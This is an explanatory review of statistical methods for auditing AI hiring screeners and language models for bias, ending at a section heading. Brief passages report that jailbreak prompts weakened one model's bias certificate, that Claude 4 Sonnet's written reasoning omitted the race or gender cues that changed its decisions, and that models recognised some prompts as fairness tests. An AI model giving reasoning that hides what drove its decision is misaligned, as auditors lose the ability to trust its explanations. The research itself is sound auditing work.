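In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested whether sequential audits need fewer queries when the auditor sees more than the final decision. They audited small neural networks that predict whether someone earns over $50,000, with a limit of 5 points on the gap between men and women. After each query, their test compares how well the data fit a gap above the limit and a gap within it. The auditor declares a violation if a gap above the limit fits 16 times as well as a gap within it, and compliance if it fits only about a fifth as well. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, the audit is inconclusive.

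Some auditors saw only the model's decisions. Others saw its scores (estimated probabilities) or its logits (the raw numbers it converts into probabilities). The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for two models that violated the limit.

| Data | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census survey | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, a standard benchmark | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

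The size of the violation affected the number of queries more than the type of access did. With access only to decisions, the audit took 12 times as many queries when the gap was 9.2 points as when it was 17.2. On the California data, access to logits cut the number of queries by about two-thirds, but access to scores hardly reduced it.

On the California data, a quarter of the sequential audits that used only decisions ended without a verdict, while a fixed sample of 4,000 gave the right answer in all 20 runs. Sequential audits did worse when testing for equal opportunity. A model trained on the Adult data had a gap of 7.5 points among people who earned over $50,000. In that test, 80% of the sequential audits reached no verdict, while a fixed sample of 3,362 people was right every time. When sequential audits failed, they were usually inconclusive rather than wrong. Pitsiorlas and colleagues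 do not claim that their stopping rule guarantees exact error rates, so a regulator that needed such a guarantee would do better with the betting method.

Another problem is that the audits using scores or logits compared the groups' averages, not the rates at which the model selected people. The gap in averages can differ from the gap in selection rates. If a screener recommends everyone who scores above 0.5, and gives everyone in group A a score of 0.9 and everyone in group B a score of 0.6, it recommends everyone in both groups even though their average scores differ by 0.3. An auditor might use scores as an early warning, but should check any finding against the model's decisions.

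In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained a separate neural network to estimate each classifier's demographic parity gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Seeing the classifier's internal layers reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points, while more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided that the estimating network was reasonably large. They suggest that access helped less because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

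The two studies measured different things: one counted the queries needed for a verdict, and the other measured the error of an estimate. Still, an auditor who wants to measure a gap in selection rates, and who must choose between deeper access and permission to send more queries, should probably choose the queries.

Sequential methods need more samples when the system is fair. *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis, adapted a method for checking election results to the four-fifths rule and tried it on data collected for New York City's hiring audits. The method detected every violation, but to verify that a tool was fair across several groups, it had to sample 66% of the data on average.

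### Choosing the most informative queries

Auditors can use fewer queries by stopping early, as sequential tests do, or by choosing queries that are likely to be informative, which is called active auditing. The Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), which Hartmann and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies active auditing to language models that the auditor can query but not inspect.

BAFA is designed to audit systems that give each text a score, such as hate-speech filters. It estimates how much a system's accuracy differs between texts about two groups, not how much selection rates differ. It measures accuracy by the AUC, which for a hate-speech filter is the chance that a random hateful comment about a group scores higher than a random harmless comment about the same group. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The auditor needs a large pool of texts and must already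 know which group each concerns and what the correct answer is.

The procedure repeats the following steps:

1. The auditor sends the system a few texts, covering both groups and both correct answers, and records the scores.
2. The auditor trains two small language models, called surrogates, to reproduce those scores to within 0.01. Within that constraint, the first surrogate makes the AUC gap as large as possible, and the second makes it as small as possible.
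3. The gaps of the two surrogates form a range. Its midpoint is the current estimate, and its width indicates how much the answers so far have left open.
4. The auditor runs both surrogates on texts that the system has not yet seen and finds the ones where their scores differ most. The answers to these should do most to narrow the range.
5. The auditor sends the 16 texts with the largest disagreements to the system, with an adjustment to stop any group from dominating, and retrains the surrogates on all the answers.

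The auditor can stop once half the width of the range is below a chosen error. BAFA needs far fewer queries than random sampling because the surrogates learn patterns that also hold for texts the auditor never sends.

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a hate-speech classifier and on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies. They had deliberately biased the classifier to have an AUC gap of about 0.14, while GPT-4.1-mini's gap between men and women was only 0.02 to 0.045. They compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws at random from each group in proportion to its size.

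| System | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 queries | 5,956 queries |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest reduction, from 5,956 queries to 144, was 41-fold, but it came from the system with the large artificial bias. For GPT-4.1-mini, the number of queries fell about fivefold at the strict target and by less than a third at the loose one. The loose target means little for that model because the true gap was below 0.05, so an auditor could have met the target by guessing zero without sending any queries.

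The surrogates accounted for most of the reduction in queries. When Hartmann and colleagues kept the surrogates but chose the texts by stratified sampling, the hate-speech audit took 457 queries. So the surrogates reduced the number about 13-fold, and choosing queries by disagreement reduced it by a further factor of about three.

These counts also make BAFA look slightly more practical than it is. They show when the average error over 20 runs fell below the target, which Hartmann and colleagues could tell only because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would have to use the range to decide when to stop, and the experiments did not use that stopping rule. The range contained the true gap at least 95% of the time for the hate-speech classifier, but only 33 to 37% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because the small surrogates imitated the much larger model poorly. The misses were small,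 about 0.01 on average, but they occurred about two times out of three, so the range is not a confidence interval and an auditor should not present it to a court as one.

BAFA was also less accurate than stratified sampling for roughly the first 100 queries to GPT-4.1-mini, so it would be a poor choice for a very small audit. It uses fewer queries but more computation, and a full run took 4 to 6 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The extra computation is worthwhile if the vendor limits queries or charges a lot for them. If queries are cheap and the auditor wants to know the screener's selection rates, a random sample of 1,000 applicants per group is simpler and gives a dependable margin of error.

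## Testing pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute

A random sample can show that the screener recommends fewer people from group B, but not why. The screener may react to something that reveals the group, such as a name, or the two groups' applications may differ in other ways, such as years of experience. In a paired test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute or a signal of it, and compares the outputs. If the screener recommends a résumé under one name and rejects the same résumé under another, a difference in experience cannot explain the different results.

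### From fictitious applicants to software

Social scientists developed the method to study human employers. In some early studies, researchers sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews. But no two people match in everything an interviewer might notice, and actors who know a study's purpose may behave differently. Correspondence studies avoid both problems by using written applications.

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is the best-known example. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They sent most employers four, two of higher quality and two of lower quality. They randomly gave one résumé of each quality a name found mainly among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers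 called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.67. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

The four résumés had different contents because a recruiter would probably notice four copies of the same one. Random assignment evens out these differences over thousands of résumés, but not within a single set of four. When the screener is software, the auditor can resubmit the same résumé with only the name changed, and a screener that keeps no record of past applications will treat it as new.

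Software is also much easier to test this way than employers are. Bertrand and Mullainathan's fieldwork lasted almost a year, and the supply of new ads limited its size. Employers called nobody back for 83% of the ads, so those ads provided no information about the gap. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) collected answers to 24,024 pairs of applications from each of 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*.

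### Testing without knowing the right answer

Paired tests also avoid the oracle problem, because the auditor does not need to know whether an applicant deserves an interview. Software testers use the same idea in metamorphic testing, where they check a relation between several outputs instead of comparing each one with a correct answer. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 still knows that sin(1.2) equals sin(π − 1.2), so if a program gives different values for the two, at least one is wrong.

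For the screener, the relation is that two résumés differing only in name should get the same recommendation. A violation does not show which recommendation was wrong, and a screener that rejects everybody would pass the test.

Someone also has to decide whether the attribute should affect the output. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) exclude questions such as how to prepare for becoming a parent, because a good answer might reasonably depend on the user's sex.

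### McNemar's test

Suppose the auditor submits each of 1,000 résumés twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B.

| | B version recommended | B version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A version recommended** | 440 | 60 |
| **A version rejected** | 30 | 470 |

The screener recommends 50% of the A versions and 47% of the B versions, a gap of 3 percentage points. It gives both versions the same answer in 910 pairs, so the whole gap comes from the other 90, called discordant pairs. If the name had no systematic effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either version.

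McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b pairs that favour only the A version and c pairs that favour only the B version,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10.

The p-value is about 0.002, meaning that 90 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 0.2% of the time. (Some researchers, including Gao and colleagues, subtract 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. That gives 9.3 here, and the p-value is still about 0.002.)

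The same gap would not be statistically significant if the auditor had compared 1,000 applicants from group A with 1,000 different applicants from group B. At selection rates of 50% and 47%, the p-value would be about 0.18. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the auditor would need about 4,350 people per group, but only about 780 pairs. Pairing helps because the quality of a résumé usually affects selection far more than the name on it. With independent samples, one group may get stronger résumés by chance. A paired test prevents this by using every résumé for both groups.

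### What paired audits of language models have found

Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a real US job ad and an invented candidate, and asked it whether to call the candidate for a phone interview. The table shows results for four of the models. The impact ratios are approximate, calculated from the published callback rates and gaps.

| Model (release) | Pairs favouring only the White-sounding name | Pairs favouring only the Black-sounding name | Gap | Impact ratio |
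|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.1 points for White names | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0 points for Black names | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | 543 | 792 | 1.0 point for Black names | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.1 points for Black names (not significant) | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White-sounding names. The 13 later models either favoured Black-sounding names or showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training after 2023 may explain it. But the study included only one model from 2023, so it provides little evidence about the older generation.

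The gaps are also small. With 24,024 pairs, McNemar's test can detect differences far too small to breach the four-fifths rule. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model that called back about a quarter of applicants and favoured women by 5.8 percentage points. Its impact ratio for men was roughly 0.79, against the rule's threshold of 0.8.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a gender gap in the other direction when they asked models about pay. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 3% on average. GPT-4o-mini, one of the five, estimated $899 more for the male versions when prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter. In Gao and colleagues' audit,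 the same model had called women back more often, by 1.85 points. A model could invite more women to interview and still suggest lower salaries for them, so an auditor who tested only one of these outputs would get a misleading picture of the model.

However, Keita and colleagues' pairs differed in more than gender. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The wording affected salaries in every model they tested. In models where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. The full gap therefore overstates how much the models responded to gender alone.

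In a third audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 points, with an interval that excluded gaps larger than about half a point.

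An auditor cannot assume which group a model will favour. Newer models may well be less biased in simple hiring tests, but a result for one model or kind of output is weak evidence about another.

### When any change can alter the answer

GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no average gap between Black- and White-sounding names, yet its answer changed with the name in 1,775 pairs (7%). This might be because the model favours different groups for different jobs, or because borderline decisions change after any small edit.

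In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation on medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, but rewording a sentence without changing its meaning did so 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every swap with a harmless edit of about the same length, because longer edits change more answers.

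McNemar's test already gives some protection against mistaking random changes for bias, since random changes should favour each group about equally often. It can still mislead if a particular name shifts the answer for reasons unrelated to the group, such as its length or rarity. Comparing the number of changed decisions with the number after a harmless edit can also miss bias. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in short biographies, the share of people a model classified as professors or nurses hardly changed more than it did after a rewording. But the model's underlying scores moved consistently towards "nurse" when the person became a woman. An auditor who sees only decisions would probably miss this shift, though it could matter for applicants close to the cut-off.

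A model's random choice of words can also change its answer when the input stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend measuring how often this happens and using the same random seed, which fixes those choices, for both inputs in a pair. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain treatment and found no racial or sex difference that held across the models after correction. The choice of model and settings mattered much more. Depending on the configuration, the same White male reference patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

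### What a name conveys besides race or gender

A résumé rarely states the applicant's race, so auditors usually signal it with a name. But a name can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check how educated the mothers of children with each name tended to be, and found that the mothers' education had little relationship with callback rates. This suggests that employers in 2001 were not responding mainly to class, but a language model might respond to class differently.

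Names can also suggest age. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were distinctive among babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, which suited young applicants in 2001. Gao and colleagues drew some of their names from the same list, though people born in those years are around 50 in 2026. Since the Black- and White-sounding names come from the same years, any effect of age may cancel out, but the results might not hold for names common among younger applicants.

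Using many names for each group prevents one odd name from determining the result, but it does not help if most of a group's names share an association with class or foreignness. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a paired audit of AI agents, the names coded as Hispanic did not isolate race. If a screener rejects people called Jamal because it associates the name with poverty, those applicants still lose interviews. The auditor has found a real disadvantage but cannot say that race alone caused it.

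A name also does not stand in for every other signal of race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, signalling the user's race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often did. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested that the model favoured Black users and others suggested the opposite. An audit that uses only names could therefore miss bias against applicants whose writing reveals their background.

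### Artificial prompts and realistic ones

Most audits give the model a short prompt, but an employer's prompt may include a description of the company and strict instructions about whom to accept. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such details affect bias. They gave models real résumés with different names and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was below about 2 points in all four open models they tested. When they added Meta's name, a location and text from the company's careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash grew to between 6 and 9 points.

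The effect was hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this last test, Karvonen and Marks used an older version of Claude because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. The written reasoning did not help find the bias. In 63 cases where changing a candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

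The experiment used older models, and even its longer prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on an audit of the underlying model when the employer uses its own prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their finding of no significant gap may not apply to a screener built on the same models. The auditor should send the pairs through the complete screener, with the prompt and settings it uses for real applicants.

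A model may also behave differently when the prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications with names from different racial groups, and the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually said it was a test for fairness or bias. But they also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. This kind of side-by-side comparison is therefore uninformative, and the equal ranks don't show that the models were hiding a preference. An auditor would do better to submit the versions separately, among other applications.

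### Certifying a family of pairs

An audit of 1,000 pairs covers a tiny share of the pairs an auditor could construct. Chaudhary and colleagues use random sampling to extend the result to a much larger, predefined family of prompts. Their procedure gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's responses to a random set of matching prompts will be unbiased.

In one experiment, the matching prompts have the model complete a sentence about someone's profession, once for a man and once for a woman. The procedure puts the same random string of tokens in front of both prompts and uses an automated detector to judge whether the two responses show bias. It does this for 50 random strings. The precision depends on these 50 draws, not on the huge number of possible strings.

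If all 50 draws are unbiased, the lower bound L of the 95% confidence interval is the value for which 50 unbiased draws in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

L^50 = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.93.

The certificate then gives a range of 93% to 100% for the probability of an unbiased result. This calculation uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which does not rely on a large-sample approximation. Chaudhary and colleagues calculated such intervals for 250 sentences about professions, and the average interval for GPT-4 was 92% to 100%. On 48 statements of racial stereotypes, the average for Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, was 71% to 92%.

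A certificate applies only to the family of prompts from which the auditor sampled. For Mistral-7B, the average interval on the sentences about professions fell from 92–100% to 22–42% when mixtures of jailbreaks, prompts that people wrote to get around a model's safety training, replaced the random strings. A certificate also depends on the detector, because the interval describes how often the detector finds no bias, which may differ from how often people would find none. In the experiment on professions, the detector agreed with human judgement in only 76% of cases.

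An auditor of the screener would not need such a detector, because the two recommendations either match or differ. The family could consist of all the employer's past applications, each combined with names from a fixed list. If 910 of 1,000 random pairs matched, the 95% interval for the share of matching pairs would be about 89% to 93%. This estimate complements McNemar's test, which only compares the numbers of the two kinds of discordant pair. If 45 pairs favoured the A version and 45 the B version, χ² would be zero, even though the two recommendations differed in 9% of the pairs.

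### Equal treatment can still produce unequal outcomes

The vendor could make the screener pass every name test by deleting names before the software reads the résumés. But the screener could still recommend 50% of group A and 40% of group B, like the earlier screener that looks only at a certificate, because other parts of a résumé can be proxies for the group.

Karvonen and Marks demonstrated this by adding a line to anonymous résumés about membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard or Morehouse, or mostly White and of similar standing, such as Georgetown or Emory. Several models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges. A college can signal more than race, but the models had probably inferred race from it, because the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised a pattern inside the models that they had linked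 to race using separate data.

A paired test can help explain a gap in selection rates. Suppose the auditor takes the 1,000 real applications from group B, replaces the names with typical group A names, and finds that the screener now recommends 430 instead of 400. The names account for 3 of the 10 percentage points between the groups. The remaining 7 come from other differences between the applications, which could be qualifications, proxies for the group, or both.

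The auditor could test a suspected proxy the same way, for instance by replacing one college with another. But unlike a name, an applicant's college may be relevant to the job, so a different recommendation is not necessarily wrong. The auditor would need evidence that the college predicts how well people do the job.

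## How averages hide bias against particular groups

The tests described so far compare two groups across all their applications. But a screener can favour a group for one job and disadvantage it for another, and an average over both jobs will hide this. Suppose an employer uses the screener for warehouse and finance jobs, and 1,000 people from each group apply for each job.

| Job | Recommended from A | Recommended from B | Impact ratio |
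|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

An auditor who pooled the finance and warehouse jobs would find equal recommendation rates for the two groups. But people from group B who want to work in finance are only two-thirds as likely to be recommended as their counterparts in group A, and extra warehouse interviews don't help them.

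Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the screener recommends 60% of both groups for warehouse jobs and 20% of both for finance jobs. If 750 of group A's 1,000 applicants choose the warehouse but only 500 of group B's 1,000 do, the screener recommends 500 people from A and 400 from B. These rates of 50% and 40% match the running example and give a pooled impact ratio of 0.8, although the ratio for each job is 1.

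### The pymetrics study

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that pooling concealed disparities in real hiring. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with online games instead of résumés. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 applicants for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

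The games measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. The average position received 2,404 applications, so the researchers assumed that employers rarely considered anyone the model had not recommended.

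Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled applications across positions and found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. The new pooled figures also show none. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, which is above the guidelines' four-fifths threshold.

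But US guidelines are meant to identify discrimination by a particular employer in a particular job, so Bommasani and colleagues recalculated the ratios for each position. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 tested (10.62%) | 47 of 883 tested (5.32%) |
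| The group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Members of the group who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Extra recommendations if the models had selected the group at the highest group's rate | 11,513 (7.45% of applications) | 29,320 (3.75% of applications) |

The rows count different things, and press reports have confused them. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), in Fortune, said that bias had tainted "over 25% of Black applicants". The 25.87% is a share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.70%. Neither is the share of people who lost an opportunity, because the models recommended many of those who applied to these positions. The last row comes closer to measuring that loss. The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions, out of 1,746,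 that the researchers could test for Black applicants. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

The affected positions made up a tenth of those tested but received a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. One likely reason is that a disparity is easier to establish statistically in a position with many applicants. Equally large disparities in positions with fewer applicants could therefore have gone undetected.

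Even pooling similar jobs hid most of the disparities. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 16.7% of the tested positions showed an adverse impact on them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which a pooled ratio fell below 0.8. New York City's guidance for hiring audits appears to have auditors merge data across positions and employers, which would hide the same disparities.

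### How much of this could be chance

Splitting the data by position leaves fewer people in each comparison, so ratios vary more by chance. If a fair model has a 50% chance of recommending each applicant, and 20 people apply from each of two groups, then 46% of the time one group's rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's. Also requiring the difference to be statistically significant reduces this to about 4%.

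A false-alarm rate of 5% is still too high when an auditor tests hundreds of positions, because the auditor would expect to flag about 39 of 772 fair ones. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. For 100 tests and a 5% limit, the thresholds are 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.001 for the second, and so on up to 0.05. The auditor finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that result and all those ranked before it.

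The correction reduced the number of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, and on Asian applicants from 75 to 47. For Hispanic applicants, the number fell from 46 to 6, so most of those disparities may have been due to chance. The researchers note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can investigate a single employer. An employer that checks one position has run only one test and doesn't need to correct for the other 771.

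False alarms can also arise because the comparison group is the one the model selected most often, which may have come out highest by chance. With four equally large groups and a fair model, a given group would fall significantly below the highest one about 6% of the time, slightly more than the nominal 5%. This effect is far too small to explain 136 positions out of 772.

Missing data are a bigger weakness, because about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. The researchers think they therefore undercounted the affected applicants and positions. That is plausible, but uneven disclosure can also make the impact ratios too high or too low. Some of the gaps are less worrying because employers, not applicants, decided whether pymetrics could ask for this information.

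The study also can't show that any employer broke the law. It has no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and an employer may be able to justify a disparity by validating the test. Many applicants were outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule does not apply. The study doesn't establish what caused the disparities either. Co-author Sarah Bana guessed in an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race (*Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith, 2026). One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone living in poverty may have good reasons to be cautious.

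### When the same people are rejected everywhere

A rejection rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether a vendor's models spread rejections widely or reject the same people repeatedly. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were rejected by the models for all four. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Among those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

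The models share inputs, which helps explain the pattern. Applicants can take the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reuses the results for later applications. In addition, 42 models each screened applicants for more than one company. Bommasani and colleagues found no such pattern in an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured callbacks, so the comparison is suggestive but not exact.

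The researchers could test whether the rejected applicants had simply chosen unsuitable jobs, because the models always give the same answer to the same game results. They asked pymetrics to run data from 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models and obtained complete results for 939. Each of these applicants got recommendations from at least 52 models.

Nobody applies to 495 jobs, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version. For each applicant, they included only models that had assessed someone who applied to one of the same positions as that applicant, an average of 145 models. Applicants had to try 25 models, drawn at random from these, before the share rejected by every model fell below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. This replay suggests that applying more widely helps, but less than applicants might expect. It doesn't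 show whether the models repeatedly rejected people who would have done the jobs well.

### Gaps that appear only in combinations

Averages over people can mislead in the same way as averages over jobs. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. If a screener recommends every Black man and every White woman, and nobody else, it recommends 50% of each race and 50% of each sex. Auditors who checked race and sex separately would find an impact ratio of 1 for both, even though the screener rejects every Black woman and every White man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen unintentionally.

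In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) documented the best-known real case of a gap at the intersection of two attributes. They tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. Two existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so they compiled a new one from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types.

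The systems from IBM, Face++ and Microsoft all did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* reports error rates for darker-skinned women of close to 35% for IBM, 34.5% for Face++ and 20.8% for Microsoft.

An unbalanced test set could easily have hidden this. If a system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else, and darker-skinned women made up 5% of the test set, its overall error rate would be only 2.5%. The new set had about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to measure an error rate of 34.7% to within about 6 points. A small sample was sufficient because the gap was very large and Buolamwini and Gebru had decided in advance which four groups to compare.

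The pymetrics data also show more adverse impact when race and sex are combined. When applicants were grouped by sex alone, 17 positions had an adverse impact on women. Grouping them by both race and sex showed that 56 positions had an adverse impact on Black women, and those positions received 43.84% of Black women's applications. For Black men, 71 positions had an adverse impact, and those received 35.43% of Black men's applications. Both shares are higher than the 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole, but part of the increase comes from the method. Each group is compared with the group that has the highest rate. With about eight smaller groups instead of about four larger ones, that highest rate tends to be higher, which lowers the other groups' ratios.

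### Too many groups to test one by one

The number of combinations grows very quickly. Suppose an auditor records ten yes/no attributes, such as whether an applicant is over 40 or has a disability. A group can require "yes", require "no" or leave the attribute unspecified, so there are

3^10 = 59,049 groups.

If the screener were perfectly fair, testing each group at the 5% level would still produce about 2,950 false alarms in 59,049 tests. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it makes real bias much harder to detect. With 385 people in each of two groups and selection rates of 50% and 40%, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting the gap. After the correction, the chance is about 2%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 1,630 people per group.

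Many groups will never have that many members. If 2,000 applicants were spread evenly among the 1,024 groups that specify all ten attributes, each group would have about two. An auditor who uses a strict test will miss bias against small groups, but using a lenient one will lead to accusations against fair screeners. Collecting more data eases this tradeoff but does not remove it.

Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by weighting each disparity by the size of the group. If α is the group's share of all applicants and β is the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, a screener passes when

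α × β ≤ γ

for every group in a chosen collection, where γ is the auditor's limit. A group with 5% of applicants and a 20-point difference scores 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, the same as a group with half the applicants and a 2-point difference. The weighting makes the audit statistically feasible, but at a price. If the screener recommends half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, that group scores only 0.005 and passes a limit of 0.01.

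The auditor also has to choose the groups before looking at the results. Otherwise, they could define a group as "everyone the screener wrongly rejected", and no imperfect screener would pass.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

Even with plenty of data, finding the worst-treated group can take too much computation. A computer can quickly check the 59,049 groups that 10 yes/no attributes define, but 50 attributes define about 7 × 10^23. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair group is essentially equivalent to a known machine learning problem, finding a rule that predicts outcomes better than guessing.

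The connection is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a screener recommends 50% of all applicants but only 30% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. It must then recommend 55% of everyone else. Someone who guessed "reject" for members of the group and "recommend" for the rest would be right

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 55% = 58%

of the time, instead of 50%. The reverse also holds. If a rule based only on protected attributes predicts the screener's decisions better than chance, either the people who fit the rule or those who don't are a group with a disparity. An auditor can therefore search for unfair treatment by training a model to predict the decisions from race, sex, age and so on.

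Because the two problems are equivalent, auditing is as hard as learning. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve the auditing problem efficiently in every case, even for groups defined by simple combinations of yes/no attributes. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often work well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression methods to audit and train classifiers on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. But when such a search finds no bias against any group, the classifier may still be biased against one.

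### Valid margins for many groups at once

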